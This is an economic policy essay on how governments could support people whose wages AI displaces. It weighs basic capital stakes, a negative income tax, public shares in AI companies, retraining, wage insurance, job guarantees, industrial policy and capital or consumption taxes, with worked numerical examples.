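The size of stake that will support a given income is the income divided by the real return, meaning the return after inflation. At a real return of 4%, an income of $16,000 takes:

$16,000 ÷ 0.04 = $400,000

For about 270 million American adults, that comes to $108 trillion. The US stock market was worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, so UBC could not have replaced wages in that economy even if the government had confiscated every listed share. Norway has saved close to the required amount per person, but that took decades of oil revenue, and its population is smaller than London's.

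The amount of capital each person needs depends heavily on the rate of return. It is $800,000 at 2% but only $200,000 at 8%. Fast growth after AGI might raise returns and would create much more capital to share, so UBC should become more affordable in the futures where it is more necessary.

But if someone spends her whole 4% return each year, her stake keeps the same value while the rest of the economy gets richer. If average incomes grow by 2% a year and she wants to keep up, she has to reinvest half of her return and live on the rest. To have $16,000 to live on in the first year, she would need a stake of $800,000.

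Current schemes and proposals are tiny by comparison. Trump Accounts start with $1,000 from the government for eligible children. At 4%, that grows to about $2,000 by age 18, enough to produce $80 a year. Families can add up to $5,000 annually, and a family that did so every year would have about $130,000 by then. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between children unless the government paid in much more for the poorer ones. California looked at seeding a public fund with a 1% tax on companies' revenue from activities that depend on people's data. Berggruen and Gardels report that the consultants who modelled the tax estimated it would have raised $434 million a year on 2021 figures, or about $11 per Californian. AI has increased the revenue of Californian companies since then, but without investment returns, even a hundred times as much would take centuries to build $400,000 for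 each person.

Compounding helps, but it works slowly. If a government put $5,000 a year into an account earning 4%, the balance would reach $400,000 after about 37 years. A single deposit of $1,000 would take about 153 years to reach the same amount.

The speed of AI's arrival therefore matters a great deal. Governments respond quickly when unemployment jumps, and Imas told Patel that a jump of two or three percentage points could be enough. They can get cheques to people within weeks, but they can't make people's savings compound faster. If most displacement comes within ten years, the state would have to transfer a huge block of existing shares to make UBC large enough, and it would have to take or buy those shares from their owners.

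Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing for a future with unprecedented unemployment, and prefers expanded unemployment insurance in a milder one. That order is sensible for payments but works poorly for capital. A government that waited for unprecedented unemployment before starting a fund would begin saving when its tax revenue from wages was falling and AI companies' shares might already be very expensive. However, money put into a fund early can't be spent on schools or hospitals, and it will look wasted if AGI turns out to be mild. Keeping the fund modest limits that loss, because a diversified portfolio is still worth having if nobody loses their job.

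### How capital fits with a negative income tax

Constantin described the DeepMind Institute's agenda as ranging from safety to "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth". Press coverage has also presented Jacobs and Imas as preferring UBC to a basic income in their essay. The paper's abstract, however, puts a negative income tax first and doesn't mention UBC.

Preferring UBC to a basic income would not contradict the paper's strategy. Someone could want a negative income tax immediately, to help people pay their bills after their income falls, and UBC as soon as a fund can grow, to influence who owns the economy in thirty years.

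There is still some tension between them, because a later government could abolish a negative income tax as easily as a basic income. The abstract's aim to "democratise the gains" is also ambiguous. A negative income tax would share the money made from AI, but the technology's present owners would still make the decisions about it.

The two policies can work well together if the negative income tax counts returns on capital as income. For example, a person with no job could own capital that earns 4% and be covered by the earlier scheme, which has a guarantee of $16,000 and a withdrawal rate of 40%.

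| Her stake | Return on it | Negative income tax payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | $14,400 | $18,400 |
| $400,000 | $16,000 | $9,600 | $25,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The payment supports her while her stake is small and shrinks as the stake grows, so parliament doesn't have to decide when to switch from one policy to the other. If her shares do badly, the payment rises again. But she loses 40 cents of each dollar her capital earns, so this version gives her less reason to save than UBC alone would.

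### Losing or selling the stake

Capital can lose value at the worst time. Between 2007 and 2009, the S&P 500 fell by more than half, during a recession in which many workers lost their jobs. A person with $400,000 in a fund tracking the index would have had under $200,000 left. If she had kept withdrawing $16,000 a year, she would have been taking out more than 8% of that annually. A sovereign wealth fund can pay the same amount in good and bad years, but an individual has to cut her spending or hope for a recovery.

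Displacement by AI could differ from a recession because the technology that cuts a worker's wages might also raise the value of her shares. This is a good argument for owning capital as insurance against AI, but a weaker one for owning only AI companies, because competition might force them to sell their services cheaply. The profits could then go to chipmakers, landowners near power stations, or ordinary firms that use AI to cut costs. A broad fund would gain in any of these cases. It should also invest abroad, particularly if its own country has no large AI companies.

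Sam Altman prefers ownership to fixed cash payments, an approach that carries an unusual form of this risk. He wants people to have a share "in whatever the AI creates", according to *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). He has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to part of a powerful AI system to use, sell or donate. But computing power usually loses value as newer chips arrive, and a person whose whole stake is computing time has no protection against a glut of it.

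Even a well-chosen stake does little good if its owner sells it for far less than it is worth. In 1992, Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was severe and few people knew what the companies were worth, so many sold their vouchers for a small sum or handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Ownership soon became highly concentrated. A ban on sales would have kept ownership more widely spread, but it would also have prevented families from selling shares to buy food.

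Restrictions on sale can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A woman with $400,000 in shares that she can't sell may lose her home over $5,000 of unpaid rent. A government could let people sell a small percentage each year, or sell some in a medical emergency, but every exception weakens the protection. It would also have to stop people from borrowing against their shares, because someone whose dividends all go to a lender is in much the same position as someone who has sold. Trammell and Ho note that a basic income might need a similar rule, like the existing American ban on borrowing against Social Security.

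If people can't sell or vote their shares, UBC starts to look like a basic income that varies with company profits. Its remaining advantage is that the state would find it legally harder to stop the payments. The rights to vote and sell make UBC distinctive, but they also create most of its practical problems.

### American proposals for public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue in the United States in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders made the largest proposal, introducing legislation for the federal government to take 50% of major AI companies. He estimates that the resulting sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use its voting shares to block decisions that harmed the public, and families would receive an annual dividend of 5%. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to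 separate them so that the public's stake was in the AI business.

A 5% dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American, the same as Alaska's dividend in 2025 and a sixteenth of the $16,000 guarantee. At that valuation, dividends from half of the AI industry would usefully supplement people's income but come nowhere near replacing it.

OpenAI proposed that it and other major AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. At Sanders's valuation of the industry, the combined stake would be worth $700 billion, and a 4% return would pay each American about $80 a year. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), the Washington Sun later reported that Altman had rejected such a plan in private. If so, that is hard to reconcile with his public support for shared ownership. President Trump has acquired government stakes in as many as thirty companies, including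 steelmakers and the chipmaker Intel. When Time asked him in October about doing the same with AI companies, he said, "I might." Stakes like these add to the government's assets but give citizens no claim of their own.

Cameron, a blogger, opposes the Sanders plan, arguing that the government can't sustainably use the same shares both to control companies and to pay families. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and a 5% dividend is about ten times what their shares typically pay in cash. The fund would have to sell shares to cover the difference, losing votes each time.

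By the arithmetic, Cameron is right, but the fund would lose control gradually. If the companies paid 0.5% in dividends and the fund sold 4.5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 32% in ten years and 13% in thirty. A third of the votes would still give the fund a great deal of influence in a company whose other shares are widely spread. The fund could also sell more slowly by paying families less.

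Cameron's objection about the fund's value is harder to answer. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors would pay less for companies whose largest shareholder intended to do that. The $7 trillion is therefore an estimate of what the shares would be worth if their owners wanted the companies to grow. Cameron adds that a government can regulate AI by passing laws, which would also cover companies in which it owns no shares.

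A large public stake might even make regulation harder. Suppose a safety agency wanted to delay a powerful new model, and the delay would cut every family's dividend by $300. Many angry voters would complain to their politicians. The government might also be tempted to give contracts to the companies it owned and to go easy on them in court. But a public stake could also make delays easier. A private owner loses money by accepting a delay that its competitors refuse, while a fund that held half of every major AI company could delay them all, and it would matter less to the fund which one fell behind.

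Norway's fund avoids most of these conflicts by investing only outside the country and holding no more than 10% of the votes in any company. It can't direct those companies, which is a serious limitation for anyone who accepts the argument from power. An American fund could also keep its stakes small, but investing only abroad would be harder because so many of the leading AI companies are American. It could instead buy a small stake in every large company at home and abroad, leave AI safety to the law, and publish how it voted. That would give citizens a growing share of the returns but much less say over AI than Sanders wants.

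## Keeping people in work: training, wage insurance, job guarantees and industrial policy

A negative income tax or a block of shares makes up for lost wages. Governments can also try to keep people earning wages by preparing them for other jobs, paying employers not to dismiss them, or creating work. DeepMind's strategy includes one such measure, the "targeted industrial policy" that supports its negative income tax. The paper's abstract doesn't say what that policy would target, or whether the twenty-four measures include retraining, wage insurance or job guarantees. The outline of the essay by Jacobs and Imas doesn't name its eleven policies either, so neither document shows how these measures scored. But governments have run most of them for decades, and what each one depends on is fairly clear.

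### Retraining for a particular industry

Retraining works when employers have vacancies that displaced workers could fill with the right skills. Even then, general training programmes have a poor record. In a US trial across 28 local areas in the 2010s, some jobseekers could get money for a course, and others only advice and help with their search. Over the next 30 months, the first group earned no more than the second.

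Programmes built around one industry do much better. The provider asks local employers which skills they are short of, picks applicants who are likely to finish, teaches towards a recognised certificate and helps with the job search. The economist Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%, largely by getting people into better-paid occupations. In one of the trials, WorkAdvance, four providers chose at random which of about 2,500 suitable applicants to offer places. Per Scholas, a New York provider that taught computer support, raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, but another provider in the city had no clear effect.

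Those results are hard to extend to everyone AI might displace. The WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one applicant in five, and AI now does computer support well. Cheng and Schaal (2026) point out in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* that it is unclear which industries people should retrain for. A provider that follows employers' vacancies can change a twelve-week course quickly, but someone starting a three-year degree has to guess what AI will be able to do when they finish.

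Retraining also depends on there being enough vacancies. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of unemployed young graduates who got intensive help with finding a job, from none in some areas to all in others. Those who got help were more likely to find work, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Retraining has the same weakness. If 1,000 laid-off analysts train as electricians and local firms need 600, 400 won't get those jobs however good the course is. Retraining therefore suits mild shocks, and perhaps the early years of a severe one, when AI can do office work but robots can't yet rewire a house.

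### Wage insurance and short-time work

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. The American version covered workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade and whose new job paid less than $50,000. It replaced half of the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one got $5,000 a year, which brought their income to $45,000. Unemployment benefit gives people some reason to hold out for a better offer, whereas wage insurance pays only once they are working again.

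The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who were just old enough to qualify for the wage insurance scheme with workers who were slightly too young. Cheng and Schaal report that the scheme made people 8% to 17% more likely to have a job and largely paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. That is unusually good value for a labour programme, but the scheme stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022.

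Wage insurance doesn't cover workers whose pay falls while they stay in the same job. A designer whose employer keeps her on at two-thirds of her old pay gets nothing. If Imas is right that AI will affect wages before employment, many workers could be in her position. A government could extend the insurance to pay cuts within a job, but then an employer and a worker could agree on a cut and let the state make up half of it. Wage insurance also helps only workers who find another job, and it ends after two years on the assumption that their pay will recover, so it can soften a single drop in pay but not a long series of them.

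Short-time work schemes support workers before they are laid off. Under Germany's version, Kurzarbeit, a firm short of orders cuts hours instead of staff, so it still has its trained workers when orders recover. The state replaces 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. If a childless machinist who normally takes home €2,000 a month has her hours halved, she gets about €1,000 from her employer and €600 from the state.

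Cheng and Schaal credit Kurzarbeit with helping to make Germany the only G7 country where unemployment did not rise in the 2008 financial crisis. Cautious hiring before the crisis and banked overtime that many workers could use up also helped. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied a similar Italian scheme by comparing firms that qualified for it with firms that didn't. The subsidies kept many more people on the payroll during the recession but gave workers no lasting advantage after they ended.

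Short-time work is acceptable in a recession, when the aim is to get through a bad year. But suppose a translation agency permanently loses half its work to AI. If the state tops up the translators' pay for twelve months, they start looking for new jobs a year later than they could have. Short-time work fails at a much lower level of disruption than the other measures, because even a small loss of work defeats it if the loss is permanent.

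### The job guarantee in Marienthal

With a job guarantee, the state offers work to anyone who wants it and can't find it elsewhere. The best evidence from a rich country comes from Marienthal, near Vienna, which was already famous for unemployment. In the early 1930s, after the textile mill there closed, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the families who had depended on it. People had far more free time than before but did less with it, and even borrowed fewer library books.

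In 2020, Austria's employment service began offering a job to every resident of one town who had been out of work for at least nine months. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme and summarise the results in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). Almost everyone accepted the offer. To estimate what would have happened without the scheme, they compared the town with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of similar towns chosen to match its earlier record.

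Each eligible person worked about 555 days more over the programme, and long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Some of the extra work was in ordinary jobs or self-employment. People who had just lost a job found work faster than those in the comparison towns, despite worries that they would stop looking and wait for a guaranteed job. Participants also had more structured days, more social contact and more recognition from others.

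The net cost was about €220 per participant a month, and participants' incomes rose by €153. In the German basic income trial, which Kasy also worked on, the state lost about 7.5 cents in tax and social insurance revenue for every euro it would have paid out. At that rate, raising incomes by €153 with cash alone would have cost about €164. Austria therefore paid very roughly €55 a month more for the benefits of a job other than income, which seems cheap.

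A job guarantee like Marienthal's would cost more in many other countries. Austria pays benefits to the long-term unemployed indefinitely, so much of the wage bill replaced money the state would have spent anyway. Most American states stop paying benefits after about six months. Marienthal's programme also covered only one small town. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, US unemployment reaches nearly 12%, or about 20 million people. If each job cost $40,000 a year in wages, equipment and supervision, hiring all 20 million would cost $800 billion a year before any savings. The Works Progress Administration, the largest American jobs programme of the 1930s, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak.

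A job guarantee doesn't rely on private employers, so it could still operate near the post-labour asymptote, when retraining and wage insurance would be useless. But it would be hard to find work for people that machines couldn't do better, and without such work the guarantee would amount to a cash payment conditional on attendance.

### What industrial policy could target

Industrial policy can have very different effects on jobs depending on what it subsidises. Cheng and Schaal's examples include investment in data centres, publicly owned AI models, tax breaks for firms that train their staff, and wage subsidies in education and elderly care.

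Data centres are the weakest candidate for industrial policy meant to protect jobs, because they need many builders for a year or two and very few staff afterwards. In 2016 the watchdog Good Jobs First put the average cost of eleven large American data-centre subsidy deals at almost $2 million a job. A country might still want data centres for tax revenue or national security. But the subsidies would go to companies such as Google, which is a reason to ask DeepMind's researchers exactly what they mean by "targeted".

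Subsidising care work is much more direct. South Korea's programme for older workers provided jobs for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. In a private market, the subsidy has to cover the gap between the wage and what the buyer will pay. If a carer costs £15 an hour and a family will pay £10, the state has to add £5. If a capable care robot then becomes available for £4 an hour, a family with no preference between the two will pay only £4 for the human, and the subsidy rises to £11. The policy becomes more expensive as machines improve, except where people prefer a human carer.

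Governments can also try to promote what several leading economists call "pro-worker AI", which makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Governments in rich countries have some leverage because they pay for much of the health care and schooling. For example, a health service could buy software that helps nurses diagnose common illnesses, and change its rules to let nurses treat those illnesses.

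Making workers more productive doesn't always save their jobs, though. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an early AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour. If the number of calls stays the same, a firm that needed 100 agents now needs 87. If it passes the whole saving on to customers, the number of agents it needs is:

100 × 1.15^(ε − 1)

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. With ε at 2, the firm grows to 115 agents, and with ε at 0.5 it shrinks to 93. Hardly anyone rings a helpline more often because the calls have become cheaper to answer, so a helpful tool in a call centre probably still reduces the number of jobs. Physiotherapy and private tutoring are better targets, because many people who want them can't afford them.

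Steering may also work only for a time. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved and the human had nothing to add. A nurse working with an AI diagnostic assistant could likewise end up adding nothing to the diagnosis, though patients may still want her in the room.

Governments sometimes back the wrong companies. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a loan of about $535 million to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt two years later. The same department lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid nine years early. Any investor who backs new technology has some failures, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence against the approach. The larger problem with AI is speed, since the jobs a subsidy is meant to protect may change during the two years an official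 spends designing it.

The evidence that firms capture subsidies is stronger. Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues studied British investment grants using changes in which areas qualified. Where the maximum subsidy rose by ten percentage points, manufacturing employment rose by about 10%, but the whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without doing anything extra. The US Paycheck Protection Program gave firms forgivable loans to keep their staff during the pandemic. David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

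Subsidies for keeping workers can easily go to jobs that firms would have kept anyway. If a firm with 100 workers gets $5,000 for each one it keeps, and it would have kept 95 of them without the subsidy, the state pays $500,000 to save five jobs, or $100,000 for each. A government can reduce the waste by favouring small firms, paying only for jobs above last year's number, and paying after the firm has kept or added the jobs. These measures are easier to apply to a narrowly defined group, which is one good argument for targeting the subsidy.

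Industrial policy usefully complements a negative income tax, which supports people's incomes but doesn't create work. Industrial policy can create work, though it doesn't reach everyone. A care assistant on low pay could benefit from both.

### Slowing displacement or cushioning it

The Brookings think tank's *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) sorts policies for AI's effects on workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Taken in their ordinary sense, brakes slow displacement, steers influence how firms use AI, and buffers cushion the people it harms. "Shifts" is the vaguest term, but it fits lasting changes in where people's income comes from, such as wider ownership of capital. Wage insurance is a buffer and pro-worker AI is a steer. A job guarantee is harder to place because it cushions the loss of one job by supplying another.

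The argument for slowing AI adoption is that gradual change does less damage than fast change of the same size. Suppose AI will eventually do 30% of the work in an occupation, and 3.5% of its workers retire or leave each year. Over ten years, departures alone would shrink the workforce by 30%, so nobody would have to be laid off. Over two years, departures would shrink it by only about 7%, and nearly a quarter of the original staff would lose their jobs.

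The slower version still hurts young people, because employers stop hiring while they wait for existing workers to leave. This already seems to be happening in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Customers also pay more. New Jersey bans drivers from filling their own tanks, which keeps petrol station attendants in work at the expense of everyone who buys petrol there. The ban lasts partly because the attendants' service can't be imported. A similar rule for software or accounting would send customers abroad.

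A buffer lets prices fall and firms reorganise, then compensates the people who lose out, so in theory it leaves more for everybody to share. But it needs tax revenue every year and a government willing to keep spending it. A brake needs neither, so it tempts politicians even when it costs more overall. A permanent brake has to become stricter as AI improves. A temporary one is easiest to defend when the government uses the time it gains, for example to build a payment system or a public fund.

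Most current American proposals aim to buffer workers against disruption. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes and costs a new kind of insurance against AI disruption. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* prefers targeted, adaptive measures to sweeping ones because it expects AI's effects to be uneven, a sensible choice if that expectation is right. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread displacement would require other responses as well. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that policymakers should act now despite uncertainty about the scale of dislocation.

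### What a job provides besides money

The best reason to preserve jobs is that many people get much more from work than pay. If pay were the only benefit, sending people money would usually be simpler. Jahoda called the other benefits "latent", and they include a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose and social standing.

Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, argues in *On AI* (2026) that basic income and shared ownership plans undervalue the purpose and connection people get from work, and that paying for them would crowd out spending on new jobs. He recalls that President Franklin Roosevelt chose to employ people who were out of work in the 1930s, even though his aides told him that sending them cheques could cost much less. Roosevelt believed that taxpayers would support the unemployed more willingly if they saw them contributing.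 If Roosevelt was right, a negative income tax may have less secure political support than a jobs programme that costs more.

Sperling also cites a finding that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, one of Roosevelt's programmes, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. That finding comes mainly from comparing men who served longer with men who left sooner, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

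An experiment in Bangladesh is more convincing because it separated the effect of work from the effect of money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to a job, weekly cash of equal value, or neither. The job improved their psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But there is very little else to do in a refugee camp. A retired teacher with a garden, a choir and grandchildren can get most of what the refugees gained without a job.

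The DeepMind Institute has published *What is work for?*, an essay on the subject. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) surveys research on people without paid work, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. It finds that how not working affects wellbeing depends on whether people chose to leave work, whether they have other sources of the benefits work provides besides pay, and how their society regards people without jobs. Unemployed people are often badly off in all three respects, so their unhappiness is poor evidence of how people would feel in a society where few need to work.

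A German study by Clemens Hetschko and two colleagues supports this reply. It followed long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became noticeably more satisfied with their lives. Being called retired rather than unemployed seems to have mattered a great deal, because retirement is a respectable reason for not working, while unemployed people are expected to be looking for a job.

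The German basic income trial supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Kasy and Lehner report large improvements in mental health and sense of purpose, and a substantial share of the gains lasted after the payments ended. However, the recipients mostly kept their jobs, so the trial shows that money can improve the lives of people who work, but doesn't show that it can replace work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity concludes that basic income and job guarantees suit different people, with cash as a general floor and guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed.

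Some people doubt that there will be a shortage of purpose. Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026) predicts that many jobs will still need people, that leisure will increase, and that too much meaning may be more of a problem than too little. The speaker's evidence is that AI has made him busier. That is plausible for someone whose work AI makes more valuable, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to a payroll clerk who has just lost her job.

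The reply is strongest in the long run, because attitudes to unemployment may soften once it is common. But someone who loses her job in the first wave of job losses will live among neighbours who still have theirs, and she can't look back on a finished career as a pensioner can. So for the first decade or so, there is a good case for spending more on a guaranteed job than it would cost to pay the same income in cash, especially for people who want a job and have been out of work for months.

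Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, suspects that some technologists like basic income because they don't think most people's efforts are worth much. She argues that employment makes people more secure because others come to depend on them. The kind of job therefore matters. A carer who visits an old man every morning has someone depending on her, but a worker whose task exists only to occupy her does not.

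## Paying for support when wages shrink

When someone loses her wages to AI, the government has to support her and also loses the tax she used to pay. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from income and payroll taxes, so widespread job losses would raise spending while reducing revenue.

Suppose a country has 100 people who each earn $60,000. It has a negative income tax with a guarantee of $16,000, but nobody receives payments at first because $60,000 is well above the income at which they stop. The government spends $1.5 million a year on schools, hospitals and everything else, funded by a 25% tax on wages. Then some people lose all their earnings.

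| People with no earnings | Cost of support | Remaining wages | Support as a share of remaining wages | Wage tax needed for support and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $6.0 million | 0% | 25% |
| 30 | $480,000 | $4.2 million | 11.4% | 47% |
| 50 | $800,000 | $3.0 million | 26.7% | 77% |
| 80 | $1.28 million | $1.2 million | 107% | 232% |

When 30 out of 100 people are out of work, the tax rate on the other 70 nearly doubles, because they have to cover the taxes those 30 used to pay as well as the cost of support, which looks manageable by itself. When 80 are out of work, support alone costs more than the remaining workers earn.

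But the country may be no poorer. If machines now do the work, the income goes to their owners. Suppose capital earned $4 million at the start, making national income $10 million, and output hasn't changed. After 80 people lose their jobs, wages are $1.2 million and capital earns $8.8 million. Support and the government's other spending together cost $2.78 million, or 28% of national income, which would be a low tax burden in many rich countries. The government can collect that much only by taxing income from capital or the spending that income pays for.

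"Economic Policy for AGI" assesses taxation measures, but its abstract gives no conclusion about which taxes should fund the negative income tax. Ordinarily, people above the break-even income would pay for those below it through the same income tax. This works near the post-labour asymptote only if the tax covers capital income as well as wages.

### How far growth would help

Faster growth would make support easier to afford. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much it would help the US federal budget in their four scenarios. They compare each with Congressional Budget Office forecasts, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

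| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 49% of GDP lower |
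| Major permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

Debt still rises in every case, to 136% of GDP in the first scenario and 126% in the others. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, only two points come from higher revenue, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, so they fall behind workers' incomes as productivity grows. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because politicians have usually kept taxes and most programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP.

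Higher inequality makes the debt figures look better because the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. The budget improves while four-fifths of the population gain nothing, and a government that spent the extra revenue on them would lose much of the improvement.

In the fourth scenario, the economy ends up 35% larger than it would have been without AI. AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as in the second scenario but lowers debt by the same amount, 49% of GDP, because all the extra income goes to capital and the researchers expect the government to collect only about 15% of it. To estimate that share, they use a tax rate of 10% on new investments that earn an ordinary return and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits, assume that half of AI's income comes from each, and subtract something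 for evasion. If workers in the top fifth shared the gain and it were taxed at the 25.9% rate, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The shift from wages to capital therefore eliminates almost half of the debt reduction that faster growth would otherwise bring.

The 49% leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. A rough calculation suggests this omission is tolerable. Six per cent of the labour force is about 10 million people, and paying each of them $16,000 would cost $160 billion a year, or about 0.5% of GDP. If the job losses built up steadily over 30 years and the guarantee grew in line with the economy, the payments would add about 8% of GDP to the debt, plus interest. But 94% of workers still have jobs in this scenario, so it is much milder than the examples with 30 or 80 people out of work.

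Higher interest rates could also offset some of the gain. The Congressional Budget Office expects faster growth to raise rates, and without that increase, debt in the first scenario would be lower by another 12% of GDP. After AGI, rates could rise much more. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek ties the long-run interest rate to what machines earn after depreciation. For a government whose debt equals a year's GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs another 1% of GDP a year.

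### Why wage taxes run out

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. If s is the labour share and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls, the maximum revenue as a share of output is:

s / (1 + ε·s)

With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages could raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and 5% when it is 5%. American governments currently collect about 25% of GDP in tax. A wage tax could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%, and even at 29% the rate would have to be 87.5%. Wages could still rise in dollars as the labour share fell, if output grew fast enough, but the cost of public services and of a guarantee linked to average income would grow too.

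Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, labour matters much less, but people still own the machines and spend the income. Taxes on consumption then become the main source of revenue. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, and governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

The case for consumption taxes in the first stage is that they tax wealth when it is spent, without discouraging saving. Suppose a woman can spend $100 now or invest it at 4% for 30 years and have $324. With a 25% tax on purchases, she can buy $80 of goods now or $259 later. Waiting multiplies what she can buy by 3.24, just as it would with no tax. But if the government takes 25% of her investment returns instead, she earns 3% a year and ends up with $243. Waiting then multiplies her money by only 2.43, so she has less reason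 to save, and the economy ends up with fewer machines and buildings.

A consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the tax on purchases is τ (tau), the equivalent rate on wages and wealth is τ/(1 + τ), so a 25% consumption tax matches a 20% tax on both. The implicit tax on wealth makes a consumption tax attractive when most inequality comes from wealth. Some people would think it unfair, however, because a pensioner who paid income tax on her salary for 40 years would pay again when she spent her savings.

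People who live on the guarantee would pay the tax too. If a 25% consumption tax were passed on fully in prices, $16,000 would buy only what $12,800 bought before. The government would have to raise the guarantee to $20,000 to restore its value, so some of the revenue would return to the people who had paid it. A rich person who bought goods worth $1 million before tax would pay $250,000 in tax and get nothing back, so the tax and the guarantee together would redistribute income heavily.

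### Comparing the alternatives

The taxes that governments might use instead of wage taxes fall on different people and fail in different ways.

| Tax on | Who mostly bears it | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Anyone who spends, including pensioners and people on benefits | Buying things instead of making them at home | Cash sales and shopping abroad |
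| Unusually high profits | Shareholders | Very little, in principle | Moving profits to low-tax countries |
| All income from capital | Savers, and workers if firms invest less | Saving and investment | Holding assets without selling them, or moving money abroad |
| Robots | Their owners at first, then customers | Automation, including the useful kind | Relabelling machines, or producing abroad |
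| AI use | Mostly AI companies' customers | Using AI, even where it saves money | Running a downloaded model privately |

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy with no labour, the ideal consumption tax is as high as possible, because there is no work for it to discourage. A real government would reach a practical limit much sooner. Raising 25% of GDP entirely from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%, and at rates like that more people would pay in cash or shop across a border to avoid the tax. Some would also do more untaxed work at home. For example, the tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't apply to washing up by hand, so a family might decide not to buy one.

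Where consumption taxes reach these limits, the next option is to tax profits, particularly rents. In economics, a rent is any return above the minimum that would have made an investment worthwhile. A company that would have built a data centre for a 7% return, but earns 30% because it has no competitors, would still build it if the government took most of the difference. Land, radio frequencies and datasets that nobody can copy also produce rents.

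A cash-flow tax is one way to tax rents but not ordinary returns. A company deducts its whole investment from taxable income immediately and pays tax on everything it later earns. At a 30% rate, deducting a $100 million investment saves the company $30 million, so the government has in effect paid for 30% of the project and takes 30% of the proceeds. A project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing. But a failed company may have no profits from which to deduct its losses, and a successful company's huge profits may partly be a reward for having risked failure. A government that taxed successful companies heavily and refunded nothing to failed ones would discourage risky research.

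OpenAI called in 2026 for governments to rely more on capital-based revenue. That agrees with the general direction of this analysis, but the phrase could cover very different taxes. A young AI company that reinvests heavily and reports losses would pay nothing under a tax on profits. Its shareholders could become billionaires without paying capital gains tax until they sold their shares. In the United States, if they kept the shares for life and left them to their children, no one would ever pay that tax on the gains up to then.

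Closing that loophole is one of the simpler options. Dynan and colleagues cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who would combine it with higher income tax on top earners and a return to the older, higher rate on company profits. None of these changes requires a new kind of tax. A wealth tax would apply to unsold shares, and a Californian proposal would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. Jasper Boll, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the state's billionaires paid about 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. But a wealth tax would require officials to value private companies, and it is unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal one.

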